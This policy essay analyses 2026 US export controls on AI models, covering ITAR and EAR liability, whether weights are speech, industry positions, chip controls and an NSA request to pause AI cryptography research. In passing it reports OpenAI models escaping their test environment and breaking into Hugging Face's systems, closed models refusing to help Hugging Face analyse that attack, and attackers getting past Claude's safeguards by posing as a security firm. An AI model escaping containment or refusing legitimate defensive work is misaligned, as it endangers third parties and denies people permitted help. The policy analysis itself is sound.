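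It is also unsettled who would be responsible for such an export. Under the EAR, the exporter is the person in the United States with authority to "determine and control" the sending of an item. ITAR does not explicitly define the exporter, but it implies much the same role. A user in China who asks for a missile design is the recipient, so Just Security argues that the exporter must be the company that built the model and gave the user access. The company decides what safeguards to install and whom to admit. BIS's cloud opinions give companies a partial defence by treating the customer as the exporter of transfers the customer initiates. That defence is weaker when the company's own model has written the controlled information.

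Civil liability for export violations does not require intent, so a company could owe a fine even if a user obtained controlled information by jailbreaking its model. Open-weight models raise a different problem, because someone who runs a downloaded copy can produce the same information without the developer's involvement.

### Public information and private answers

Companies might reply that they trained their models on public text, and both ITAR and the EAR exempt public information. The exemption will cover much of a model's output about weapons. But it can fail to cover a design that nobody has published, which a model may produce by combining facts from many sources. A chemist who works out a controlled process from 20 open papers has likewise created something new.

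ITAR also recognises fewer ways for information to become public than the EAR does, so it could restrict a fact from an obscure website that the EAR would not. A model's answer does not become public just because anyone can use the model, since a private reply to one person is not a publication.

A company can't simply tell its model to withhold controlled answers. An expert may need hours to compare technical details with the regulations, and must then find out whether the information is already public. The result can also depend on the reader's nationality and location. The Just Security essay gives the example of an answer that needs no licence for a Canadian in Canada but counts as a deemed export to a South African in the United States. For a Russian in Russia, the law might forbid it altogether. The model has no information about users except what they tell it, and they can lie or hide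 their location.

Compliance is hardest for a service that anyone can join. A company that sells only to named organisations can check identities and restrict use by contract, but it still has to classify the model's answers. A public service could refuse all questions about aerospace, advanced manufacturing and the many other controlled fields, but it would then be much less useful to students and civilian engineers. Because no filter will catch everything, the Institute's researchers recommend strict standards for the most sensitive technologies and more flexibility elsewhere.

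Commerce could also argue indirectly for controlling access, by pointing to a model's dangerous outputs. If a company's filters do not work, officials might say that only a ban can keep controlled answers from reaching foreigners. Rozenshtein thinks a blanket ban would depend on this factual claim, which Anthropic disputed. The Harvard essay objects on legal grounds that answers nobody has yet requested are only potential access to technology. Lutnick's letter also named the models themselves and did not specify any controlled information they might produce.

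### What a place on the munitions list would change

The State Department could avoid some of these problems by putting a class of AI models on the munitions list, if the Defense Department agreed. A model that the NSA uses for test attacks on the government's own networks might well provide the military or intelligence advantage that a listing requires, even if most customers used it for civilian work.

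Today's list usually doesn't cover a general-purpose model because many entries apply only to software "specially designed" for a military item. State could change that by writing an entry based on what a model can do, much as it set weight and endurance limits for underwater vehicles. A limit for AI would be harder to write because a model's performance on a hacking test varies with its instructions, tools and time allowed.

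If State listed a model, its developer would have to register with the department and get permission before giving the weights or related technical data to foreign persons, including its own foreign employees. ITAR also covers defense services, and State could argue that a company provides one whenever it runs a listed model for a foreign customer over the internet. Nobody has tested this argument, but it is stronger than Commerce's claim that access is an export.

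A company would also find a listing harder to fight in court. The Arms Export Control Act bars judges from reviewing the government's decision to designate something a defense article. The company could still bring a constitutional claim.

### Are weights speech?

The First Amendment might protect a developer's right to publish model weights, as it protects source code under the Junger decision, but national security can outweigh that protection.

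Rozenshtein (2024), in *There Is No General First Amendment Right to Distribute Machine-Learning Model Weights*, argues that weights differ from source code because they work mainly as instructions to a machine. A programmer can read Bernstein's code and learn how his encryption worked, but nobody can learn a model's ideas by reading billions of numbers. Lawfare's *AI Safety Laws Are Not (Necessarily) a First Amendment Problem* similarly argues that a limit on sharing dangerous weights concerns what the weights do, and that courts have upheld such limits even for source code, which expresses far more than weights.

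Another essay in Lawfare takes the opposite position, arguing that language models are models of human expression and so have a good, though contestable, claim to be "pure speech" themselves. The government would then have to meet strict scrutiny, which requires a compelling reason and a narrowly drawn rule. CDT (2024), a civil liberties group, told the Commerce Department, more modestly, that the First Amendment may require officials to tailor any rules on open models.

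The argument that code is functional rather than expressive looks stronger for weights than for source code, because the encryption cases depended on people being able to read the code. But weights may deserve some First Amendment protection when researchers publish them for others to study and modify. If courts treated weights as the Junger court treated source code, the government could still win by showing a real danger that a narrower rule would not prevent. The worldwide availability of similar models would make that harder to show.

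Anthropic would gain less than an open-weight developer from such a ruling, because it doesn't publish its weights. A ban on access raises a separate issue for people who use a model to write or find information. The first Lawfare essay argues that AI output is generally not protected human expression, but accepts that courts should guard against overly burdensome restrictions on tools for expression. A law firm that drafts its briefs with Fable could object to a ban on those grounds.

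In *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights*, Vagle (2026) argues that any licensing regime for weights should include First Amendment protections even though it is unclear whether weights are speech. When the government licenses speech, the main protections come from *Freedman v. Maryland*, a 1965 Supreme Court case about film censorship. The government must decide quickly, a court must be able to review the decision promptly, and the government must bear the burden of justifying a ban. The *Bernstein* majority applied these requirements to the encryption rules in an opinion that the court later withdrew.

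Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had asked for some similar protections days before the June order. According to Rozenshtein, Amodei proposed letting the government block models that outside assessors found unacceptably dangerous, with safeguards against "political favoritism or arbitrary decisions". Rozenshtein wants Congress to write the standards and the process into law. Lutnick's order had neither, as it set no test that Anthropic could meet and imposed the licence requirement "until further notice".

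## Why do AI companies oppose controls on their models, and do their arguments hold?

AI companies mainly oppose controls that depend on a user's nationality or on standards that officials don't disclose. Most accept that the government should have some part in testing powerful models, and Anthropic wants a law that would let the government block dangerous ones. Their strongest objection is to the undisclosed standards. They also argue that foreigners can get similar models elsewhere. This is true for most commercial uses but less so for the newest abilities, where American companies are still some months ahead.

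### What each company wants

Anthropic opposed the June order, but said on the night it was issued that officials should be able to block the release of unsafe models under a law with clear and fair procedures. Amodei's *Policy on the AI Exponential* had already proposed such a law, modelled on aircraft certification. Outside assessors would test the most heavily trained models for four dangers: hacking, biological weapons, loss of human control, and automated AI research that could speed up the other three. Anthropic had also supported laws in California, New York and Illinois that make developers more open about their safety practices.

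OpenAI had a milder dispute with the government two weeks after the order. Axios' *OpenAI releases powerful new GPT-5.6 model under restrictions* (2026) reports that the company had expected to stagger the launch of GPT-5.6, but had not expected officials to approve each customer or to limit access to about 20 partners at first. OpenAI complied and called the arrangement voluntary. Its *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* (2026) said such a process should not become "the long-term default", because it kept the best tools from developers, cyber defenders and partners abroad. OpenAI released the model more widely on July 9.

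Later that month the dispute turned to open-weight models. Officials were considering restrictions on Chinese ones, and technology companies responded with an open letter, Microsoft's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026). Its signatories, more than 270 companies and organisations by August 3, asked policymakers to avoid "premature restrictions on open models". Amazon signed, although its chief executive's warning had helped bring about the June order. Anthropic did not sign, but it also opposed a ban.

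| Company or group | Position on controls on models | Rules or policies it supports |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Opposed the June order; opposes a ban on open-weight models | Compulsory testing, with a legal power to block releases; chip controls; state disclosure laws |
| OpenAI | Accepted a restricted launch, but not as a lasting practice; signed the open-weights letter | A repeatable federal process for new releases |
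| Google, Microsoft, Meta, Amazon, Nvidia and open-weight developers such as Mistral | Signed the open-weights letter | More computing power for start-ups; targeted rules against unlawful copying of closed models |
| Software and Information Industry Association, a trade group | Opposes case-by-case restrictions | A formal process, set by executive order or by Congress |

A company can consistently support safety tests and oppose export controls, because a safety test's result depends on what the model can do and applies to every user, while an export control depends on who the user is. The June order, for example, barred a Canadian paralegal from using Fable but would have let an American criminal use it. Just Security similarly warns that export controls on open models would do little about domestic misuse.

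Some of the same people and companies have asked for much broader limits on AI development. *Open letters about AI development* (Willison, 2026) recounts that on July 28, four days after the open-weights letter, 1,324 employees of leading AI companies asked the US government to support international work on ways to slow automated AI development. Amodei signed, as did Jakub Pachocki, the chief scientist of OpenAI, which had just joined the open-weights letter.

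### Foreign staff

A control that covers foreign persons inside the United States bars some engineers from using their own company's models. Graylin and Rosenwasser say it would bar most engineers. They cite the foreign-born share of up to 70 percent and a count by MacroPolo, a research group, which found that more than two-thirds of the top AI researchers working in the United States had trained abroad.

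Both figures include naturalised citizens and green-card holders, who are not foreign persons. The leading laboratories do not appear to publish what share of their technical staff are foreign persons. Suppose a company has 1,000 engineers, 700 born abroad. If half of those 700 have citizenship or a green card, the company has 350 foreign persons. If four-fifths do, it has 140. A ban would shut out most of the engineers only if more than 500 of the 700 had neither. The 70 percent figure does not show this, though it is possible at a young company that hires many recent graduates.

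The controls would probably burden Chinese and Indian engineers disproportionately, because the United States limits green cards by country of birth and applicants from those two countries often wait longest.

The government can exempt employees, as it did for Anthropic's foreign staff two weeks into the June controls. If officials granted exemptions before a control took effect, the company could keep its teams together. Exemptions would be harder to get under ITAR, at least for Chinese citizens, because the State Department's policy is to refuse exports to China. They also do little for recruitment, since a graduate choosing between San Francisco and London may not want a job that depends on one. The talent argument therefore holds against a sudden ban, but it is much weaker against a control with quick and reliable exemptions.

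### Foreign customers

AI companies sell to businesses that operate in many countries. Anthropic has an agreement with Tata Consultancy Services, an Indian company, to provide its Claude models to 50,000 employees in 56 countries. An order like the one in June would cut off nearly all of those employees unless Commerce issued a licence.

Graylin and Rosenwasser argue that the harm outlasts the order. They say foreign governments and businesses learned in June that they can lose access to American AI overnight, and will look for alternatives. As evidence, they cite national AI projects in Singapore and the United Arab Emirates that build on Alibaba's Qwen models. But K2-Think, the Emirati model, came out in 2025, so the June order can't have caused that choice.

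Anthropic's revenue shows no sign of a mass departure of customers. It reached $16.8 billion in the third quarter of 2026, up 45 percent in three months, according to *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026). Growth had slowed, which Mowshowitz attributes mainly to stronger competition, disappointing Anthropic models and the company's rules on keeping Fable customers' data.

These figures do not separate foreign customers from American ones, and a ministry with a two-year contract could not easily have left by September. An 18-day shutdown is also a poor guide to the effect of a permanent control. *The China Clause* (Zhou, 2026) reports that Anthropic itself warned investors that future US rules could stop it serving customers linked to China and require new technical controls on access, but companies list many unlikely risks in such filings, partly to protect themselves from lawsuits.

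Officials could answer much of the objection by giving customers in allied countries a standing exemption, as the top tier of the Diffusion Rule did for chips. Customers elsewhere would still have reason to worry, and even an ally might doubt an exemption that officials could cancel with a single letter.

### Can foreigners get the same thing elsewhere?

Export lawyers say a product has "foreign availability" when a supplier outside US control offers a comparable one. Controlling such a product may cost an American company sales without denying the buyer anything.

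The best Chinese models are some months behind the best American ones. In July 2026 the Chinese open-weight model Kimi K3 surprised Silicon Valley by approaching the performance of leading US models, according to Axios' *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei says he does not support open-weight AI ban* (2026). In a statement for Anthropic that month, Amodei said Chinese developers could get within a few months of the American frontier by training their models on American models' answers, a technique called distillation.

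How much a few months matter depends on the user. A French bank that wants help writing software could switch to Kimi K3 and lose little. An intelligence service looking for flaws that nobody else can find wants the best model available, and an older one may not be a substitute.

The June dispute produced some direct comparisons of hacking ability. *Why Washington’s AI Export Control Couldn’t Hold* (2026) describes a test by Britain's AI Security Institute in which a model had to complete a 32-step attack on a corporate network, which the institute estimated would take a human expert 20 hours. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 completed it in one of ten attempts, and Anthropic's Mythos Preview succeeded more often. If GPT-5.5's true success rate is one in ten and attempts are independent, an attacker who tried ten times would have about a 65 percent chance of succeeding at least once. Against a real company,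 though, the failed attempts might alert the defenders.

The essay concludes that the June order did little for security because GPT-5.5 remained available. Its availability shows that the order was too narrow, not that controls are futile, because GPT-5.5 is also American and the government could have controlled both models. Anthropic's finding that the Chinese model Kimi K2.7 could spot the same flaws as Fable is better evidence of foreign availability, though it covers only the flaws in Amazon's report.

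A control on the newest abilities can therefore give defenders time before foreign developers catch up, which helps if they use it. By June, organisations in Anthropic's Project Glasswing had found more than 10,000 serious flaws in important software, and any they repair will stay repaired when foreign models improve. Once a foreign model has caught up, the control mainly reduces the American company's sales.

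### Has denying chips to China preserved the American lead?

The best available evidence on whether denying access to technology works comes from controls on chips. Graylin and Rosenwasser write that the gap between American and Chinese models narrowed during three years of tightening controls. They suggest that the controls may have sped this up by forcing Chinese companies to develop cheaper methods and their own supply of chips. Amodei's *Policy on the AI Exponential* instead calls the controls "a major contributor" to America's overall lead. *Why Washington's AI Export Control Couldn't Hold* opposes controls on models but accepts that limits on the most advanced chip-making machines slowed China's access to computing power.

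We can't judge whether the controls worked from either the narrowing gap or the American lead. The gap has narrowed, but we can't observe what Chinese laboratories would have built with unlimited Nvidia chips, and smuggling and chip rental weakened the controls. American companies lead, but they were already ahead before 2022. Distillation further complicates any conclusion drawn from the gap, because it lets a developer achieve more with fewer chips.

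China's response to Nvidia's H200 is similarly ambiguous. Graylin and Rosenwasser take Beijing's pressure on companies to buy weaker Chinese chips as a sign that China is not racing to build the most capable AI at any cost. The pressure also fits their argument that controls push China towards self-sufficiency, since a government would not want to depend on a supply that Washington had already cut off once. The controls probably left Chinese laboratories with less computing power than they would otherwise have had. They probably did not keep those laboratories more than some months behind, though nobody has established how large the delay was.

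Even if chip controls worked well, controls on models might not. Only a few factories can make advanced chips, and smuggling chips in bulk is difficult. A model is a file that someone can copy in seconds once it leaks, though remote access to a model is easier to cut off.

Distillation is also the best argument for denying access to models. Amodei says it lets Chinese companies build much better models than their chips would ordinarily allow. If so, denying those companies access to American models should slow them down, which weakens arguments, including Anthropic's, against access controls. Amodei proposes targeting large-scale distillation operations, not every foreign user. The open-weights letter instead defends distillation as a common and legitimate technique, and says the law should deal only with unlawful copying.

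### What governments can control after weights are published

*Beyond the Binary* (Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, 2025) explains that nobody can recall published weights and that users can remove a model's safeguards by training it further. The signatories of the open-weights letter also concede that modified versions are hard to trace.

An export licence is therefore of little use after publication. A developer could in theory check the identity of everyone who downloads a model, but according to Just Security, this would destroy the openness that makes such models useful. The checks would also fail as soon as one approved user reposted the file. Khawam (2026) argues in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* that controls can still work at the right "chokepoints".

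The earliest of these is the period before release. Amodei wants every sufficiently capable model, open or closed, to pass safety tests first. A US law could require this of Meta, but testing Chinese developers' models would require China's cooperation. He thinks limited cooperation against biological weapons may be possible because it would serve China's interests too.

Computing power is another, because large models need many chips to train and to serve many users. Chip controls can therefore limit what a developer builds next and how widely anyone can run it. But they cannot stop an attacker with enough hardware from running a model that is already public.

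Governments can also regulate the companies that host open models for others. Lawfare reports that US officials have considered making companies liable for hosting Chinese models, and that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent has said sanctions are "on the table". Such measures would mainly affect ordinary businesses. Amodei objects that legitimate American companies are unlikely to be the ones planning cyberattacks or biological attacks, so a ban on business use would protect American AI companies from competition without stopping the attackers.

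Just Security argues that a ban on American open-weight models would also push universities, start-ups and smaller governments towards Chinese ones, because they would still want models they could adapt. This is a good argument against a ban, but not against testing. Tech Policy Press agrees that a ban would be a terrible idea, but says this does not justify exempting open models from rules meant to reduce risk. Developers have more reason to look for mistakes before release if nobody can correct them afterwards.

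### Standards that companies cannot see

In June 2026, companies did not know what they had to do to release a new model. The Foundation for American Innovation's *What Should Be Done* (2026) argued that the administration had in practice created an involuntary licensing system, and that even officials did not seem to know which safety standards would satisfy them. Saif Khan, who advised the Commerce Department on technology under President Biden, called the approach "opaque, almost vibes-based".

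OpenAI's experience supports the complaint. According to The Decoder, OpenAI had shown officials the model and shared its plans for a limited launch, but Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick still called its chief executive, Sam Altman, about those plans. When the restrictions ended in July, a White House official told Axios that no permission for a release was "required or granted". If that is right, OpenAI had no formal decision to appeal.

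Undisclosed standards can also favour one company over another. The June order took Anthropic's best models off the market but not OpenAI's. Two days later Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth boasted that he had removed Anthropic from the Pentagon "forever", according to Fortune. This does not prove the order was punishment, but without a published test, Anthropic could not show that officials had treated it differently from its rivals.

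Companies may also keep quiet because they fear provoking officials. In The Next Web's *Silicon Valley backed Trump to kill AI regulation* (2026), an adviser to several leading laboratories says they are "walking on eggshells" because lobbying too hard might bring export controls or other retaliation. If so, their public statements may understate their opposition.

Officials have some reason for secrecy, because their evidence may be classified and a detailed public test could show attackers which abilities it misses. They also have reason to revise the tests often, because a fixed threshold can go out of date, as the 40-bit limit on encryption did. But none of this explains why a company cannot know who decides, how long the decision will take or how to challenge it.

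The industry's complaint is therefore convincing, but it supports better rules rather than no rules. Paul Lekas of the Software and Information Industry Association told Politico that there was "a real need for a formal process". Dean Ball, a former administration adviser who was about to join OpenAI, called the government's security concerns entirely legitimate but said its response was probably an overreaction.

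### Defenders and attackers

Companies argue that controls take AI models away from the people who protect computer systems, while attackers use other tools. The June order is a good example, because some of the NSA's own staff lost access to Mythos.

Another came in July, when OpenAI models escaped their test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts open models. According to Axios' *Big Tech lines up in support of open-weight AI* (2026), Hugging Face then asked leading closed models to help analyse records of the attack. The models refused on security grounds, so Hugging Face used open models that it could run itself. The incident shows why defenders value open models, and a ban on the best ones might have left Hugging Face without a good alternative. However, the refusals came from the closed models' own safeguards, not from export controls.

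Attackers also use American models when they can. In November 2025 Anthropic disclosed that a group it believed was backed by the Chinese state had used Claude Code, its programming tool, against about 30 companies and government bodies. Anthropic estimated that Claude did 80 to 90 percent of the tactical work. The attackers got past Claude's safeguards by posing as a security firm doing authorised tests.

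The attackers presumably chose Claude because it was better or easier to use than the alternatives, so losing it would have hindered them. But Anthropic already blocked users in China, and the group gained access anyway. A licence requirement would have added a legal penalty, which a foreign intelligence service has little reason to fear. It would have stopped the group only if Anthropic had also become better at identifying its users.

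The balance between attack and defence may differ between biology and software, where companies can fix a flaw and send the correction to millions of machines. Amodei worries that a capable model could help someone make a pandemic virus quickly from widely available materials, while developing and distributing a defence would take years. He therefore rejects the open-weights letter's assumption that broad access necessarily favours defenders, and wants this tested for each kind of danger. However, Bloomfield, Khawam and Schnabel (2025), in *How U.S. Export Controls Risk Undermining Biosecurity*, argue that existing export rules meant to prevent biological weapons may be making them more likely.

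### Do companies want rules that bind their rivals?

Critics accuse Anthropic of seeking regulation that would protect its business. Lyons (2026) explains in *White House AI Vetting Proposal Is Bad Policy* that requiring approval before release could do this, because Anthropic or OpenAI can afford the expense more easily than a start-up can. Karpf (2026) points out in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* that Amodei called for slower AI development when Anthropic was ahead and preparing to go public. Critics of Anthropic's stance on open weights note that free models compete with the ones it sells. Kai-Fu Lee, founder of the Chinese open-model company 01.AI, wrote that who didn't sign the open-weights letter was "far more interesting than who did".

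Amodei replies that protecting American AI companies from competition "has never been my goal". He has opposed a ban on Chinese open-weight models even though it would have removed some of Anthropic's cheapest competitors, which supports his claim. The tests he wants would also apply to Anthropic, and he has welcomed proposals to exempt less capable models, such as those from start-ups and universities.

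Writing such an exemption into law is difficult. In October 2026 President Trump's adviser David Sacks attacked a bill that he said Anthropic had written. According to 24/7 Wall St.'s *Anthropic's AI Safety Bill Reaches Beyond Big Tech, Sacks Warns* (2026), the bill would classify models trained with more than 10^25 operations as frontier systems, and Sacks warned that it would eventually catch many start-ups. His concern is reasonable, because Meta used almost four times that much computation for its largest Llama 3.1 model in 2024, and more companies can afford training on this scale as chips improve. A limit that rose over time, or one based on what a model can do, would fit Amodei's stated aim better.

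The companies on the other side of the open-weights debate also have business interests. Nvidia sells more chips if thousands of companies run their own models, as The State of AI observes, and Microsoft hosts both open and closed models. But business interests do not explain every position, since Google and OpenAI sell mostly closed models and still signed the letter. Ball, by then at OpenAI, had argued that open-weight models discourage investment in better ones, according to the International Center for Law & Economics.

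Anthropic has agreed to let independent evaluators work inside the company whether or not its rivals do the same. According to Mowshowitz's reading of Anthropic's share-sale filing, most of the company's other proposals for slowing AI development must apply to the whole industry. A company would take that position whether it wanted to burden its competitors or expected to lose its customers if it slowed down alone.

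## Why would security agencies want such controls?

Security agencies fear that foreign governments will steal American AI models or use them to break into computer systems, read encrypted secrets and design weapons. The agencies also want to use these abilities before their adversaries do. Some officials also value export controls as a way to make AI companies cooperate. The most complete example is the National Security Agency's effort in late 2026 to limit AI research on code-breaking, although much of the public account comes from unnamed sources.

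### Hacking

An attacker can exploit an unreported software flaw until the software's maker repairs it. Finding such flaws used to take skilled people a long time. A model that finds them quickly could let a small group do work that once needed a large agency.

In June 2026 the Five Eyes, an intelligence alliance of the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand, warned about attackers using advanced AI. NTD's *AI-Powered Cyberattacks on Advanced Systems May Be Months Away, Intel Agencies Warn* quotes the alliance's statement: "The timeline is not years, it is months." AI developers have issued similar warnings. Axios' *OpenAI gets cautious as Anthropic courts customers ahead of IPOs* (2026) reports that OpenAI judged its Astra model to have reached a "critical" level of hacking ability and planned to limit the strongest features to trusted testers at first. OpenAI had a commercial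 reason to sell those features widely, so holding them back is good evidence that it took the danger seriously.

The NSA wants to use the same abilities. "We want access to all the models," its deputy director, Tim Kosiba, said publicly in August, according to Defense One's *NSA wants access to ‘all’ AI models, top official says* (2026). A national security directive in June had required intelligence and defense agencies to get the most advanced models to their staff without delay. Current and former officials told the *New York Times* that the NSA was using Anthropic's Mythos to test the defenses of US military networks and evaluating how well the model could find weaknesses in Chinese, Russian, North Korean and Iranian networks.

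A model is more useful to a spy agency if the agency's targets don't have it. If the NSA and a Chinese ministry both had Mythos, the ministry could find and fix the flaws in its own network before the NSA got in. Restricting foreign access could preserve the American advantage, if only for some months.

The NSA can already get early access to AI models without export controls. Under the voluntary system that President Trump ordered in June, developers can give the government a model up to 30 days before other trusted partners receive it. But a company can decline to take part, and 30 days is a short time to break into a well-defended network.

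### Weapons and theft

ITAR restricts drawings and advice as well as weapons, because a foreign engineer with good enough instructions may be able to build a missile instead of buying one. A model could give such advice to thousands of people at once. In the Law Reform Institute's tests, every model produced probable ITAR technical data, which supports this concern, though the Institute did not check whether the answers would work. A major power with its own weapons engineers may learn little from a model. The greater danger is probably from smaller states and terrorist groups, though an export control would not stop a terrorist who was an American citizen.

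Officials also worry that rivals will steal the models. On December 8 the NSA said that foreign spies were "actively targeting" AI companies' technology and people, according to *US NSA says it is collaborating with AI firms* (2026), a Reuters report in The Straits Times. In October the Director of National Intelligence, Jay Clayton, linked a criminal case to competition in AI. Prosecutors allege that a former OpenAI employee put a recording device in an executive conference room, according to EconoTimes' *Jay Clayton Says AI Amplifies Risks to U.S. Digital Infrastructure* (2026). If the allegation is true, someone was willing to spy on a leading AI lab, but a recording of a meeting is far less valuable than a copy of a model's weights.

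Thieves would ignore a licence requirement, so controls would reduce theft mainly by forcing companies to screen their staff, limit who can reach the weights and keep records of access. The government could require those measures directly, without restricting foreign customers. Controls on foreign customers would do more against distillation, because a company needs access to a model to copy it this way.

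### What the laboratories found

Encryption is a special concern for the NSA, which protects the government's secret communications and reads those of other countries. Much of the encryption on the internet depends on mathematical problems that are easy to set and very hard to solve. RSA, one of the most widely used methods, relies on the fact that a computer can multiply two large prime numbers almost instantly but would take impractically long to recover them from the result. If someone finds a much faster way to solve the problem behind an encryption method, everyone who uses that method has to replace it.

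Replacing weak encryption protects only future messages. *The Government Should Not Restrict AI Encryption Research* (Castro, 2026) notes the NSA's warning that adversaries are already collecting encrypted information. Suppose a foreign intelligence service recorded an American embassy's messages in 2024 and learns in 2028 how to break the encryption that protected them. It can then read the old messages, even if the embassy has since switched to stronger encryption. The NSA therefore has a reason to keep a code-breaking method secret long after Americans have stopped using the weak encryption. The agency could also use the method on foreign messages it has stored.

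Some of the laboratories' work on code-breaking is public. In July, Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) described two attacks that its researchers found with Mythos Preview. One seriously weakened HAWK, a proposed method for digital signatures, and the other worked against a simplified version of AES, a widely used cipher. Neither affected a system in use. On November 30, Anthropic published four papers on a theoretical attack, requiring a quantum computer, on the mathematics behind the new "post-quantum" standards. The government wants everyone to adopt these standards because they should withstand such computers. *The world is not ending* (Caputo, Pantazi and Kay, 2026) reports that independent cryptographers said the attack was not practical.

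The findings that alarmed officials are separate, and the companies have not published them. In a joint statement on December 5, Anthropic (2026) and OpenAI said their researchers, while testing unreleased models, had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. The companies did not name the affected algorithms, but said the weaknesses lay in the mathematics, did not affect the post-quantum standards and posed no immediate threat to the public.

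The NSA had confirmed the discoveries three days earlier, saying that leading AI companies had disclosed "recent discoveries that impact the security" of some cryptographic systems in current use, according to PBS News' *Tech companies back U.S. call to upgrade encryption systems* (2026).

The seriousness of the findings is much less certain. VandeHei (2026), in *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI*, writes that the companies had not broken encryption but believed they plausibly could with enough computing power. The *Financial Times*, citing two people familiar with the findings, reported that the findings did not break RSA-2048, the version of RSA that protects many websites and banks. Neither report names its sources.

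### The request to stop

According to VandeHei, the administration and the laboratories had been discussing the problem privately since the summer. Anthropic, OpenAI and, to a lesser extent, Google told the NSA and the Commerce Department's testing office, CAISI, that they were progressing much faster than expected on the relevant mathematics. The administration then asked them to pause. One fear among intelligence officials was that China would steal the work and use it to break encryption.

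The *New York Times*, citing people familiar with the matter, reported on December 3 that the NSA had asked OpenAI and Anthropic some weeks earlier to stop their cryptography research and leave any further work to a small team that would coordinate closely with the agency. Faisal (2026) summarises the report in *NSA Asked OpenAI and Anthropic to Pause Cryptography Research, NYT Reports*. Three days later, Reuters also named Google in a report that Geo News carried as *US NSA weighing restrictions on AI-powered cryptography work* (2026).

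| Company | When it reportedly stopped | Who says so | What the company has said publicly |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | October | One unnamed source, speaking to Reuters | It has restricted access to its findings; it has not confirmed a pause |
| OpenAI | Mid-November | The Information, on an instruction to staff; unnamed sources for the NSA's role | Its chief executive says the government should decide how such work is done |
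| Google | November | Two unnamed sources, speaking to Reuters | It did not answer Reuters' questions |

OpenAI may have stopped the work for its own reasons, without any request from the NSA. Faisal, citing The Information, writes that OpenAI's chief research officer, Mark Chen, told researchers not to use the company's AI systems on mathematical problems whose solutions could break cryptography. Chen warned that a breakthrough could "melt the internet".

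Anthropic published its four papers during the period when it had reportedly stopped. The papers don't disprove the report, because Anthropic's researchers could have finished the work before October.

OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, came closest to confirming the government's role. On a podcast released on December 6, he called code-breaking research a "huge national security issue" and said the government had correctly decided that it should determine "who sees what when". The two companies' joint statement, published the day before, did not mention a pause, but it cited the cryptographer Shafi Goldwasser's argument that slowing legitimate research won't stop adversaries from making similar discoveries.

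On December 8 the NSA said it was "not slowing down advances in technology, contrary to reports", and that it was protecting the companies from hostile actors so that they could develop their technology "at full speed". The denial does not rule out the reported request, since the NSA could ask for a pause in code-breaking research while encouraging all the companies' other work. The agency did not immediately answer Reuters' request for further comment.

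The *Times*, Reuters and Axios reported that officials had asked for a pause, though they may share some sources. Together with Altman's remarks, these reports make it likely that the NSA asked and that at least some of the work stopped. VandeHei could not establish whether every company complied.

### Security clearances and a first look

Reuters' two sources also described rules that the NSA was considering. People in the AI industry would need US government security clearances for sensitive cryptography work. Companies would have to limit their customers' ability to find weaknesses in encryption with AI. The NSA would get the first look at any significant code-breaking discovery.

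The agency had shared these three proposals with the companies, according to the same sources. Reuters could not determine whether they would become formal requirements, how widely they would apply or which agency would enforce them.

A clearance requirement would be stricter than ITAR for many employees. ITAR treats a green-card holder as a US person, but the government normally gives clearances only to citizens. With a green card, the Canadian engineer in San Francisco could open the missile file but still couldn't work on code-breaking. One of Reuters' sources said the government might classify some non-American cryptographers' own work and then forbid them to read it.

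Security clearances appeal to agencies that fear spies inside the laboratories, because investigators check an applicant's foreign contacts, finances and past conduct. But the government has rarely required them for theoretical science. They work better for a project with a fixed staff and a locked room than for mathematics, where a researcher may not know a result is sensitive until after finding it.

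A compulsory first look would also go further than the NSA's review of cryptography papers in the early 1980s, which was voluntary and left authors free to ignore the agency's advice. The main worry is what the NSA would do with a discovery before anyone else heard of it. It could warn the users of a weak algorithm, or say nothing and read their messages. *NSA told AI labs to halt AI-enabled encryption research* (Wheatley, 2026) quotes Christopher Soghoian, an independent security expert, who told Reuters that with the NSA "you never know whether it is the sword or the shield" in charge.

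Castro, of the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, a think tank, gives two historical reasons for distrust. In 1993 the Clinton administration proposed the Clipper Chip, an encryption device whose keys government agencies would have held. Computer scientist Matt Blaze found a serious flaw in it, and the administration eventually dropped the plan. In 2013 documents leaked by Edward Snowden exposed the NSA's secret efforts to weaken encryption, including its influence over a federal standard for generating keys. The government's standards agency later withdrew the standard's algorithm.

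The NSA already gets much of what it reportedly wants without formal rules. Anthropic and OpenAI reported their discoveries promptly, consulted officials about what to disclose and when, and promised stronger safeguards against customers who try to develop new attacks on widely used cryptography. A formal rule would mainly matter for a company that refused to do these things or later stopped.

### Export controls as leverage

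Emil Michael, the Pentagon's under secretary for research and engineering, agreed in an October 2026 interview with The Information that export controls were an appropriate way to keep AI companies in line (Stan, 2026, *Emil Michael says export controls can keep AI labs in line*). Michael is also a vice chair of the Super Intelligence Force, the White House's AI task force, where he is responsible for the government's relations with the laboratories. A White House official had already named export controls as a possible "stick".

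Michael cited past limits on encryption exports and on foreign nationals' use of technology as precedents, and said the executive branch had many other tools, including enforcement by the Justice Department. He pointed to the June order as evidence that the government would act. According to Michael, Anthropic refused to withdraw a model with a known jailbreak and was under export controls within two hours.

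Anthropic denies that it refused to resolve the problem. The Commerce Department's letter arrived at 5:21 p.m., so Michael's two-hour timeline would fit only if the alleged refusal came well into the afternoon.

The best security argument for such controls is that they let officials act quickly. A dangerous model can reach millions of people in a day, while Congress may take years to pass a law. Officials who can act at once may also get a company to fix a problem without having to use their power.

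The Pentagon's earlier dispute with Anthropic shows why officials might want a stronger tool. In February, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth gave Anthropic an ultimatum to allow "all lawful uses" of its technology. *A Guide to the Pentagon's Dance With Anthropic and OpenAI* (Metz, 2026) reports that Anthropic was then the only company supplying AI for the Pentagon's classified systems. The Pentagon therefore could not cut it off without hurting itself. The Pentagon then labelled Anthropic a supply chain risk, but a federal judge temporarily blocked parts of the government's action. An export order can take effect the same day, and judges usually defer to the executive on exports.

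But if agencies use controls as leverage, a cooperative company with a dangerous model might escape controls that a stubborn company with a safer one would face. The threat of controls could also make companies less open. The government learned about the encryption weaknesses because the laboratories looked for them and reported what they found. If reporting a discovery could lead to a licence requirement, a company would have less reason to look for or report the next one.

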